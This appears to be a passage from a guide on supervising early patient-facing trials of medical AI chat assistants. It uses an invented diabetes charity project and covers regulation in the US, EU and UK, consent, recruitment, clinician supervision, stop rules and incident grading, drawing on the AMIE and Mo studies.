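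The invented project combines two of these, with the charity as host and a contract with the GP's clinic. MATRI's partners also divided the work among several organisations. Without a contract, clinic staff can end up responsible for problems they have no power to fix. A UK commission on the regulation of medical AI recommended in September 2026 that contracts between manufacturers and care providers set out each side's risk controls, partly to keep frontline staff from carrying the whole burden, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The diabetes project's contract should specify who phones a volunteer after a dangerous error, who pays for the GP's hours, and what happens to the trial if the GP falls ill.

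### Three questions that decide which rules apply

Broadly, research aims to produce knowledge that others can use, while an audit checks how well one service is doing. The PEACH study showed that the line between them is blurred, and the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, has called for more clarity about when work on AI counts as research (HRA, 2026). A team that recruits patients to find out whether an untested assistant is safe, and plans to publish the result, should assume it is doing research. If an ethics office says otherwise, the team should get that in writing.

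Whether the assistant is a medical device depends mainly on what its makers intend it to do, judged by their website, their instructions and the way the software works. A "not medical advice" disclaimer seldom decides the question. The invented assistant refuses to diagnose, but it also tells a person who is vomiting on dapagliflozin to seek emergency care, which looks like a medical purpose. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*, from a programme of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, warns that such systems may have abilities beyond the scope their makers validated, which increases the risk of unintended use. A statement that the assistant doesn't cover insulin is of little help if it will discuss insulin when someone asks twice.

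**Whose health data does the project use, and where do they go?** The team can answer this by tracing one message from the volunteer's phone to the charity's server, then to the company that hosts the language model, and finally to a log and a supervisor's screen. Each step may involve another organisation and another country. The project can shorten the route by using its own web page instead of a messaging service, and it can forbid the company hosting the model from keeping the messages or training on them. The logs can use study numbers instead of names, while the clinic keeps the list that links the two.

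### The United States in late 2026

Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device, but only where the users are health professionals. Under FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition. Its makers don't always need FDA's approval. The agency chooses not to enforce the requirements for some low-risk functions, and has long taken this approach to software that helps people manage a condition without suggesting specific treatment. An answer about taking metformin with food might qualify, but an instruction to go to hospital is less likely to.

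FDA's policy on wellness products probably doesn't exempt an assistant for diabetes medicines from submission to the agency. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a law firm's summary, advises companies to limit their claims to general wellness and avoid claims about specific diseases, which such an assistant can't do. By contrast, MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added AI-written wellness advice to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024 and said the feature needed no submission to FDA.

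A more promising option is to make the clinic nurse the first user. Software for professionals can fall outside the device definition if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works from ordinary medical information, supports rather than replaces the professional's judgement, and lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation. The FDA counts a single laboratory glucose result as ordinary information but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a signal pattern, so connecting a patient's sensor would bring the software back under device law. Software used for urgent decisions also fails to qualify, because the professional has no time to check the basis of its recommendations. The team would learn a good deal about accuracy from a nurse's version, but almost nothing about how patients understand the answers.

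FDA may soon change its approach. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, was open for comment until 19 October. The paper proposes no policy, but it outlines a way to sort products by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), products for patients may warrant tighter controls because lay users are less able to recognise errors. Meanwhile, a pilot scheme called TEMPO lets selected companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation, though a volunteer community shouldn't count on getting a place. MedTech Dive reports that one participant delivers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice.

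An unfunded community may not realize that its trial could need ethics review, because the general federal rules on human research mainly bind federally funded projects and institutions that have agreed to follow them. FDA has separate rules for studies of unapproved devices. These normally require ethics board approval and informed consent, even for lower-risk devices. If a device poses a significant risk, the sponsor also needs FDA's permission.

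HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers health insurers, most care providers and the contractors that handle data for them. A charity that answers strangers' questions on its own website may be outside it. If the charity handles patient data on a clinic's behalf, both it and the company hosting the model normally become contractors under the law. *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants* (Athni, 2026) surveyed five large consumer products and found that Amazon and Verily market theirs as HIPAA-compliant, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft don't market their consumer versions that way. Amazon's and Verily's are also the two that come with clinicians. A project outside HIPAA can still fall under other privacy rules, such as the Federal Trade Commission's breach-notification rule for many health apps and Washington State's broad law on consumer health data.

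State laws also restrict medical chatbots. California bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Clinics there must also label AI-written clinical messages to patients and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read the message first. Illinois prohibits AI from providing therapy. A project that recruits online can enroll volunteers from a dozen states within a day, so the simplest first step is to recruit in only one state.

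### The European Union in late 2026

The EU Medical Device Regulation probably covers an assistant that weighs an individual patient's symptoms, though it may not cover software that only looks up a leaflet. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, and an independent assessment body must examine it before sale. A trial before that point is a clinical investigation, which requires ethics review and, depending on the device and the country, notice to or approval from the national authority.

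The AI Act applies in stages, and lawmakers changed the dates this summer. The amendments were in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, including the duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI |
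| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the Act's own list of uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI within products that other EU law already regulates |

Medical devices come under the 2028 date, as EY notes. The list of uses that applies from 2027 includes the triage of emergency patients, so a project that widened its assistant into a general emergency service might fall under the earlier deadline. The delay does not cover the duty to tell patients about the AI. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the delay excludes systems that interact directly with people. Where device law and the AI Act impose similar demands, the amendments allow the EU to limit the AI Act's application through further legal acts, according to a Council statement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Until such an act exists, a small project should follow both laws.

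The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats health data as a special category. The controller needs a general legal basis for using them and must also meet a further condition, such as explicit consent or scientific research with safeguards. It will usually have to write an impact assessment, and it needs a lawful way to send any data outside the EU, for example to a model hosted in America. Agreeing to join a study and consenting to data processing are legally separate, even if both appear on one form, and teams often overlook this. The summer's amendments also widened the legal basis for some processing that detects bias, as Orrick notes. This could help a project that wants to record ethnicity to check whether the assistant's answers are worse for some groups.

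### The United Kingdom in late 2026

The MHRA said in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), a post on its MedRegs blog, that general-purpose models whose developers make no medical claims are unlikely to be medical devices, while models developed, adapted or directed for medical purposes are likely to be. A manufacturer must give the MHRA 60 days' notice before starting a clinical investigation of a device that lacks the required safety marking. A study that recruits through the National Health Service (NHS) also needs approval from the Health Research Authority and, in most cases, a research ethics committee.

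Makers of many AI products currently place their own devices in Class I, the lowest-risk class, which requires little more than registration. The commission criticised this practice for leaving regulators with a limited understanding of the risks, according to HTN. It also proposed something very close to staged release. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a government press release, compares the proposal to a learner driver's L-plates, because new models would work under close supervision and tight limits before the MHRA granted fuller authorisation. One route the commission suggested was partnerships with care providers that can show they are ready for AI. In October the government accepted all 44 recommendations, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance alone does not create this route,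 so a team starting now has to use the existing rules. A team that already works with a clinic should be well placed to use the new route if it is created.

Two NHS England clinical safety standards apply to health software in publicly funded care. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer and DCB0160 covers the organisation that uses the product. Both require a hazard log, a written safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. The diabetes team's hazard list is a good start on the log. The UK GDPR imposes much the same duties as the EU GDPR.

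The invented clinic is in England. The charity treats its assistant as a medical device and the trial as research, so it applies to the MHRA and an ethics committee. This delays the trial by some months. If the charity assumed the opposite and was wrong, it might have to stop the trial partway through and might be unable to use the data it had collected.

### What volunteers have to agree to

| What consent must cover | Wording in the invented project |
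| --- | --- |
| The volunteer is talking to an AI | You will be typing to a computer program. It is not a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. |
| It can be wrong | The assistant is unfinished. It may give a wrong answer that sounds right. Ask the clinic before you change how you take a medicine. |
| Who reads the conversations | A clinician reads your messages as you write. Reviewers and programmers see copies without your name. |
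| Emergencies | The assistant cannot call for help. If you feel seriously ill, stop typing and phone 999. |
| Refusal | Your care at the clinic will be the same whether you say yes or no. |
| Withdrawal | You can stop at any time, without a reason, by typing STOP or phoning us. We will delete your conversations if you ask within 14 days, apart from any record we must keep for safety. |
| Contact afterwards | If we find a dangerous mistake in an answer you read, may we phone you, even if you have left the trial? |

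During the consent conversation, trial staff should take particular care to explain who will read what volunteers tell the assistant. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, tested a voice assistant for wellbeing with 80 people aged 65 to 80. The participants were generally more comfortable with the assistant using their data to personalise its support than with sharing the data with clinicians or family. A volunteer who assumes that only a computer will see the conversation may admit to skipping tablets for a month, and then discover that their GP has been reading it.

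Viranda and colleagues told participants before their first session that the assistant was neither human nor a medical professional, and checked that they had understood. The diabetes team can ask each volunteer who will see their messages, what they will do if they feel very ill, and what happens to their care if they say no. If a volunteer answers wrongly, the researcher should explain again in different words. Turning people away at once would exclude the volunteers most likely to misread the assistant.

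A click-through beta agreement provides almost none of what valid consent requires. Companies write these agreements mainly to protect themselves. They offer the product "as is", accept little or no liability, and reserve the right to use whatever the tester types. The tester scrolls past several thousand words and presses a button. Nobody checks what the tester understood, and deleting the app may leave every conversation on the server. The liability clause conflicts most clearly with research rules. US rules forbid consent forms that make participants waive legal rights or release the sponsor from liability for negligence, so an ethics board would have to strike out a software company's standard liability clause. UK consumer law likewise prevents a trader from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence. A web page can still record valid consent if it is short, asks for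 each permission separately, and follows a conversation in which the patient could ask questions.

Patients should help write that page. Several of the twelve volunteers have diabetes, and they are likely to spot a frightening sentence or an unfair exclusion sooner than the pharmacist. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) also included patient groups in its work group on general health-advice chatbots. The Alzheimer's Association and the Celiac Disease Foundation sat with hospitals, Amazon and OpenAI, and the group planned a consumer label modelled on nutrition labels. However, none of the group's six named leads came from a patient organisation, and taking part does not guarantee influence over the outcome. In the diabetes project, the patient members can veto the consent wording. They can't also be trial volunteers, because they know where the assistant tends to fail and would avoid those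 areas.

### Whom to recruit first

The first volunteers should be people for whom a wrong answer is least likely to cause lasting harm. The diabetes team excludes people outside the assistant's intended use and anyone who, in the past year, has had ketoacidosis or needed another person's help with very low blood sugar. It also excludes people who have serious kidney disease, can't give consent, or have severe depression or suicidal thoughts. RAPS, a body for regulatory professionals, reports that when FDA's outside advisers considered a hypothetical therapy chatbot, they were reluctant to recommend it without a clinician's oversight for children, adolescents and people at risk of severe depression or suicide.

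Even with sensible exclusions, volunteers differ from the people who will later use the product. Viranda and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and required fluent English and the ability to use a tablet. Of the 80 people who finished, 87.5% were White, 98.8% used smartphones, and 88.8% had already used an AI chatbot. Another 18 enrolled but were not in the analysis, mostly because they withdrew or missed a session. They may include the people who found the assistant hardest to use.

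A trial can underestimate how often patients misread answers if its volunteers have more chatbot experience than the eventual users. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of experienced chatbot users and 30% of newcomers misread an answer about missed tablets. If 88.8% of the volunteers are experienced, about 12% of the volunteers will misread it. If half of the eventual users are newcomers, 20% of those users will. Recruiting more volunteers from the same website would make the team more confident in the 12% estimate without correcting it.

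### Protecting people now, or testing the assistant for them

Excluding vulnerable people from a trial protects them while the assistant's dangers are unknown, but they may then first use it after supervision has ended. The trial also can't show whether the assistant works as well for them as for other patients. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* reports that one principle to emerge from workshops with 78 members of the public was that AI should not give any group worse care.

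The dilemma is easier to resolve if "vulnerable" is split into two kinds of risk, that of misunderstanding an answer and that of being seriously harmed by a wrong one. A 78-year-old on metformin who has never used a chatbot may misread many answers, but should be in the first trial because most of those mistakes would do little damage while a clinician is watching. A 45-year-old who has had ketoacidosis should wait, since one wrong answer could be fatal even if the patient understands every word.

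Quotas work well for people who are likely to misunderstand. The team reserves places for them and keeps recruiting until it fills them. Quotas do not help people whom the trial excludes, who need a later stage of their own with closer supervision. Viranda and colleagues eventually want to help people with mild cognitive impairment, but they first tested the assistant with a broader group of older adults to find its faults, and they do not generalise the results to people with impairment. The money may run out before a later stage happens, so the diabetes charity makes it a rule not to add any excluded group to the intended-use statement until that group's own stage is complete.

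A helper, such as a daughter or an interpreter, can make it safer for a patient to take part, but the trial then tests the patient and helper together. If a daughter rewrites her mother's question and explains the answer, the result is weak evidence of how well her mother could use the assistant alone. The team should allow helpers, record when they step in, and report those conversations separately.

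### The invented recruitment plan

The clinic has 620 patients eligible for the first trial, and the team wants 60. The clinic writes to all 620, and the charity learns only the names of those who reply, expected to be about a fifth. Recruiting from the patients' forum that asked for the link would be quicker, but forum members are likely to be confident online. All the figures are invented.

| Group | Share of the 620 | If the first 60 to reply took part | Minimum places |
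| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 70 or over | 40% | 14 | 20 |
| First language not English, but able to read and type it | 25% | 6 | 12 |
| Usually wants help with health letters | 30% | 8 | 15 |
| Has never used a chatbot | 50% | 14 | 24 |

The team draws names by lot from everyone who replies, and keeps drawing for any group still below its minimum. One person can count towards several minimums.

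The minimums affect which faults the trial can detect. If a fault affected one in five people whose first language isn't English, there would be about a 26% chance that it affected none of six volunteers from that group, and about a 7% chance with twelve. If it affected one in twenty, the chance with twelve would still be 54%. Meeting the minimums can therefore expose a common problem in a group but can't show that the assistant is safe for that group.

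Letters alone probably won't fill the places. The language group has 155 people, and if 8% reply, the team gets about 12, which leaves no replacement if one is ineligible. So a health worker who speaks the clinic's most common other languages makes one phone call to each person who hasn't replied, and makes clear that saying no is fine. The team records how many people it invited in each group, how many refused, and the reasons of those who wish to give them.

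The first 20 places go to people whose only diabetes medicine is metformin, which rarely causes low blood sugar by itself. People on gliclazide or dapagliflozin join after the GP has reviewed the first 20 volunteers' conversations. Everyone receives £10 after each session, with no bonus for finishing the trial, so that nobody who wants to leave stays for the money.

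## Supervising the first conversations and stopping them when needed

Before the first conversation, the diabetes team has to decide when a clinician will see each answer and what they can still do about a bad one. Closer supervision protects volunteers better, but it costs more and makes the results harder to interpret, because a supervisor who corrects the assistant changes what happens to the patient.

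### Five ways to supervise

A clinician can approve each answer before the patient sees it, watch the conversation live, read each answer some minutes later, or read the transcript the next day. Software can also scan the messages and alert a clinician to signs of danger. The hours in the table are invented and based on an assumed 300 conversations of about 15 minutes, five for each of the 60 volunteers.

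| Form | Delay for the patient | Clinician hours | What can still reach the patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before sending | A minute or more per answer | 150 | Errors that the clinician overlooks |
| Live observer | None | 125 | Any error, until the observer notices it and steps in |
| Review within 15 minutes | None | 50, plus time on call | Any error, and often the rest of the conversation |
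| Review the next day | None | 25 | Everything. The clinician can only phone afterwards |
| Automated alerts | None | 2.5, if one conversation in ten sets off an alert | Everything, until a clinician responds to an alert. Errors that the software doesn't recognise raise none |

The live observer's 125 hours include ten minutes after each conversation for talking to the volunteer and filling in a form.

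Clinician approval before sending looks like the safest option, and US health systems already use it when AI drafts replies to patients' written messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. In real pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts, had to edit nearly all of them before sending, and did not consistently save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work.

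If the clinician rewrites half the answers in a trial, the volunteers are testing the clinician's writing. A team that has clinicians approve answers before sending them should therefore keep every original draft and grade it separately from the version it sent.

### AMIE in Boston

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice in Boston, part of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. At the end of the chat, AMIE listed diagnoses the patients might want to discuss at the visit. Their doctor or nurse practitioner received the transcript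 and a summary.

The researchers chose patients at fairly low risk. Each had one main complaint, which the clinic's triage staff had already decided was not an emergency. All were adults and existing patients of the practice whose records listed English as their primary language. They also needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervisor had to see their screen. The study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint.

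The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Twenty never completed the consent form and six missed their session, so 114 started. Technical problems on the patient's side or departures from the protocol ended seven sessions, and system failures ended five. After starting to chat, two patients turned out to meet an exclusion criterion, one because of pregnancy and one because of mental health. The remaining 100 finished, and 98 of them went on to their appointment.

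In both late exclusions, the reason on the booking differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. The diabetes team should expect this too. The clinic's records won't show every volunteer who has started insulin or become pregnant since the last visit, so the supervisor has to watch for these changes during the conversation.

Seven physicians shared the supervision. One of them watched each chat through a video call, with the patient's screen shared and the physician's own camera and microphone off. The physician had to interrupt if any of four things happened:

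- The supervisor had an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the AI.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm.
- The patient asked to stop.

The third criterion is the broadest and depends most on judgement. Brodeur and colleagues kept the criteria broad on purpose, so that many kinds of trouble would qualify, but two physicians can watch the same chat and disagree about whether it met the third criterion. A team can reduce this disagreement by training supervisors on examples, and the diabetes team's hazard list already contains several.

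As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor talked to the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected anything AMIE got wrong.

The study began with a pilot of ten patients, followed by a safety pause. Recruitment stopped while hospital staff read all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. They found no reason to change the protocol, and the study continued. Because the pause was planned from the start, the team could review the data without first having to prove that something had gone wrong.

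None of the 100 chats met a stop criterion, though the true rate could be almost 3%. Supervisors made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Two of the three remarks concerned urgency, the area where a mistake by the diabetes assistant could do the most harm. A trial should count remarks as well as stops, because a count of stops alone would miss cases where supervisors needed to add something.

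The study also compared AMIE's suggested diagnoses with the final diagnosis that three physicians settled on after reading each patient's record eight weeks after the visit. The final diagnosis was in AMIE's list of up to seven for 88 of 98 patients (90%), among the first three for 75%, and first for 56%. For 52 of the patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. Other physicians rated plans for tests and treatment without being told which came from AMIE and which from the clinicians who saw the patients. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated AMIE's plans as less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of an examination, the patient's record and the transcript of AMIE's conversation with the patient. Patients never saw AMIE's plans, so these ratings are not evidence of how safe it would be to show patients the plans.

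The study has other limits. It took place at one centre and had no comparison group, so it can't measure AMIE's benefit over ordinary care, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*. They say larger controlled studies will follow. The participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, over half of whom were above 60. The team also switched AMIE to a faster model after 50 chats. Most importantly for safety, no participant needed emergency care, so the study didn't test whether AMIE would send a real patient to an emergency department.

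Supervision kept some people from taking part. Many patients needed help with passwords, microphone permissions and screen sharing before they could start, and older patients often took longer to finish. The diabetes project can avoid many of these problems by showing the supervisor a copy of the conversation on the charity's web page, so that volunteers can use their phones without sharing anything else on their screens.

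### Mo in France

An earlier trial used lighter supervision and reached more people. Alan, a French health and insurance company with about 700,000 members, had run a chat service since 2020 where members could ask doctors medical questions. In 2024, it added Mo, an AI assistant that answers before the doctor does. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a release in three stages over four months. Only Alan's employees could use Mo at first. Alan then opened it to a small share of members, with specially chosen and trained GPs supervising, and finally to half of members, with all the service's GPs supervising once trained. Each stage lasted until Mo met the company's safety and stability targets.

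A GP had to give every message from Mo one of four ratings within 15 minutes. The lowest rating hid the message from the patient and required the GP to take over. The GP could also stop Mo at any time, and Mo never rejoined a conversation after that. When a conversation with Mo ended normally, the GP read all of it and wrote to the patient to confirm or correct the advice.

The trial ran for three weeks, from 30 September to 20 October 2024. Mo classed 640 of 1,566 conversations as out of scope because they concerned insurance or showed signs of mental distress. In a random half (474) of the 926 eligible conversations, patients were offered Mo. In the other 452, they went straight to a GP. Of the patients offered Mo, 53 didn't answer in time, 81 declined and 340 accepted, of whom 298 completed a conversation.

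| What the GPs assessed | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 1,265 messages | 45 rated poor, 3 hidden |
| 298 conversations, overall | 95% good or excellent, none dangerous |
| 298 conversations, accuracy | 95% without any inaccuracy, 1 with a potentially dangerous one |

The last two rows show that a GP found a potentially dangerous inaccuracy in one conversation, but no GP rated any conversation as dangerous overall. Both can be true because a conversation can be pleasant, thorough and mostly right, and still contain one sentence that could injure someone. If the GPs had given only an overall rating, the trial would have reported no danger. The diabetes team should therefore record each dangerous error separately, whatever the supervisor thinks of the rest of the conversation.

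The 15-minute limit also gives less protection than it seems to, because a patient could finish a conversation before the first review was due. *Conversational Medical AI* reports that the typical reply took Mo 0.2 minutes and the patient 1.1 minutes. A conversation contained about four messages from Mo, so it could be over in five or six minutes. GPs may often have reviewed messages faster than the rule required, and they reported no harm from the three they hid. Still, hiding a message after 14 minutes does little for a patient who read it in the first minute. The GP's message at the end was probably the more important safeguard, because it reached every patient who had finished, including those who had received a bad answer that nobody hid.

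Patients who used Mo rated their satisfaction slightly higher than those who saw only a GP (4.58 against 4.42 out of 5). But only 20% of eligible conversations were rated, and patients offered Mo were less likely to give a rating than the others. The patients who finished with Mo were 33 on average, and the oldest was 63, whereas 40% of the diabetes clinic's eligible patients are 70 or over. Alan paid for the study, and the GP who supervised a conversation also graded it.

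Alan has since made Mo a larger part of its service. Its November 2025 post, *Researching AI products*, says that Mo accounts for 30% of the traffic to the company's video consultations and follows up with members a few days after a conversation. Members now send it lab results and pictures of their skin. The 2024 trial excluded every conversation with an attachment, so its results don't cover this use. The post covers members' experience of Mo and gives no new error rates. The 30% figure doesn't show whether Mo sends the right people to doctors.

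### How often supervisors miss errors

Both trials rely on doctors to recognise a dangerous answer when they read it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment that tested whether they do. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 practising primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts had serious flaws. One misspelt the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one overlooked urgent signs of a blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

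Each flaw was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and seven to nine doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. Only five noticed the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

The experiment was small, and the doctors knew that no real patient would read their replies. A live observer also has an easier task in some ways, because they follow one patient and have no backlog of messages. The 65% miss rate may therefore not apply to the diabetes supervisors. But more than one draft in five in the experiment contained a flaw, while dangerous answers should be much rarer in a trial that has passed its offline tests, and people find it harder to stay alert for rare events. The researchers suspected that the many good drafts had made the doctors less watchful.

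Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

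Human review is still useful. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that clinicians' checks reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. The diabetes assistant's worst likely failures are omissions. For example, an answer about eating bland food during a stomach upset can be correct in every sentence and still leave out that a person on dapagliflozin needs emergency care.

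Missed errors also distort the trial's results. Suppose the 300 conversations contain three dangerous errors and supervisors have a 35% chance of noticing each one. About 27% of the time, the supervisors would record no dangerous errors, and the team would wrongly conclude that there were none.

### Keeping supervisors alert

Keeping a human in the loop is essential but "isn't a single solution", as the researcher Bitterman says in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems*. The diabetes project has four supervisors: the GP, a second GP, a diabetes nurse and a clinic pharmacist who did not help to build the assistant. The team takes several steps to make the supervisors' attention more reliable, and measures whether those steps work.

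The team uses planted errors to estimate how many dangerous answers its supervisors catch, much as airport security adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary bags. Volunteers must never see a planted error, so the errors appear only in practice conversations with simulated patients, which look the same as real ones on the supervisor's screen. Each of the four supervisors gets 20 practice conversations during the trial, without knowing which five contain a dangerous answer. If together they catch 14 of the 20 planted errors, the team can estimate that they catch about 70% of real ones, though this result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 46% to 88%. Even this rough estimate helps the team interpret a log with no recorded dangerous errors, since supervisors may be missing something like a third of them. Supervisors have to agree to the practice conversations beforehand,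 and the results should lead to training and shorter shifts, not blame.

The supervisor also judges how urgent each volunteer's message is before seeing the assistant's answer, by pressing one of three buttons (routine, same day or emergency). This takes a few seconds and guards against the kind of influence that misled the radiologists. If the assistant's answer is less urgent than the supervisor's choice, the screen turns red. To help catch omissions, the screen also shows a short checklist for each medicine, so the supervisor sees "vomiting?" whenever a volunteer on dapagliflozin mentions feeling unwell.

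Each supervisor watches one conversation at a time and at most four in a two-hour shift, and does no other clinic work during the shift. At four per shift, the 300 conversations take 75 shifts, or 15 weeks at five shifts a week. Supervisors rotate so that nobody works two shifts in a row and no volunteer has the same supervisor throughout. Rotation prevents one supervisor's blind spot from affecting all of a volunteer's conversations. Because a new supervisor won't know, for example, that a volunteer always plays down symptoms, each supervisor leaves a brief note for the next.

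Finally, a different clinician reads every transcript the next day, without seeing the supervisor's form. If each clinician independently missed 65% of dangerous errors, the two together would still miss 42%. The real figure would probably be higher, because an error that seems plausible to one clinician may well seem plausible to another.

### Supervised safety and unsupervised safety

Even if the supervisors were perfect, a trial without injuries would show only that the assistant was safe under supervision. In the AMIE study, a physician corrected mistakes before the patient left the call, and every patient had an appointment with another clinician within days. In the Mo trial, a GP closed each completed conversation. Any of these safeguards could stop a harmful answer from injuring a patient who might otherwise have ended up in hospital.

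Supervision also changes how patients behave. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE's patients, who knew that a physician was watching, may have been less likely to challenge it with information from the internet. Such challenges are known to make chatbots' medical advice less safe. Some supervised volunteers may also write more carefully than they would if they were using the assistant alone at night. Others may leave out a worrying symptom because they assume the supervising clinician already knows about it.

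The diabetes team can reduce the problem by asking, whenever a supervisor steps in, what would probably have happened otherwise. The GP answers from the transcript and grades the assistant's original answer as though the volunteer had followed it without a supervisor's help. A dangerous answer still counts as a dangerous error in the results, even if a supervisor corrected it within ten seconds. Each intervention then provides evidence about the assistant, but the team still has no evidence about anything the supervision prevented, such as what the volunteer would have typed next.

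### Stopping a conversation in the invented project

In the project, an observer watches every conversation live. Answers to questions about missed gliclazide tablets must also be approved before they are sent, because a wrong answer could do harm within hours. The assistant works only during supervised shifts, and at other times the page shows the clinic's phone number.

The supervisor must stop a conversation if:

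- the volunteer describes an emergency, whether or not the assistant has recognised it;
- the assistant gives, or is about to give, an answer that could seriously harm the volunteer;
- the volunteer mentions suicide or becomes very distressed;
- the volunteer turns out to belong to an excluded group;
- the volunteer asks to stop, or stops replying after describing a worrying symptom;
- the supervisor can no longer follow the conversation, for any reason.

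Software has to enforce the last rule, because a supervisor who loses their connection can't press a button. The supervisor's page sends a signal every 20 seconds, and the assistant stops answering if two signals in a row fail to arrive. At the start of each session, the supervisor also confirms the volunteer's phone number and the address where they are at that moment, so that an ambulance can reach them if they aren't at home.

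When the supervisor presses stop, a grey box covers the assistant's last answer. A fixed message tells the volunteer not to act on the answer and says a clinician is phoning now.

The first volunteer has one conversation, and the GP reads it before anyone else starts. The planned safety pause comes after the first 20 volunteers, all of whom take only metformin, have finished their 100 conversations. During the pause, the GP reads every transcript and compares the supervisors' forms with the next-day readers' notes. If the readers found dangerous errors that the supervisors missed, the supervision has failed, even if all 20 volunteers are well, and the team has to improve it before people on gliclazide or dapagliflozin join.

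### The incident procedure

An incident is any answer that was wrong enough to need correction, or any harm to a volunteer that the assistant may have contributed to. The team grades each incident on the four-point severity scale from its hazard list, so it can compare the problems it expected with those that occurred. As on that list, the grade depends on how much harm was plausible, not on how much resulted. If two clinicians disagree, the higher grade stands until the GP has reviewed the case.

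| Grade | Example | Contact with the volunteer | Who else must know, and when | Effect on the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | The assistant treats vomiting on dapagliflozin as a stomach upset | Phone call at once | Off-switch holder within 5 minutes, GP within 30 minutes, charity the same day, board within 24 hours | The whole trial pauses |
| 3 | The assistant advises a double dose of gliclazide | Phone call within 15 minutes | GP within 2 hours, charity and board by the next working day | The topic closes. A second grade 3 incident in the same group of 20 pauses the trial |
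| 2 | The assistant sends a well volunteer to an emergency department | Phone call before the volunteer sets out, if possible | GP by the end of the next working day | The GP reviews the topic after three similar incidents |
| 1 | The assistant gives a wrong but harmless answer about storage | Correction after the conversation | Weekly review of the log | None |

The rule for pausing the trial is modelled on the EMA's stopping rules for first trials of a drug. Any volunteer's unplanned hospital admission also counts as grade 4 until the GP has read their conversations and ruled out a connection.

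On the phone, the supervisor tells the volunteer which answer was wrong and what to do instead, then asks about symptoms and any tablets taken or missed since. If the volunteer doesn't answer and may be in danger, the supervisor tries once more, then calls 999 and gives the address taken at the start of the session. In less urgent cases, the supervisor keeps trying for an hour, then phones the emergency contact the volunteer named on joining. The GP phones the volunteer again the day after every grade 3 or 4 incident.

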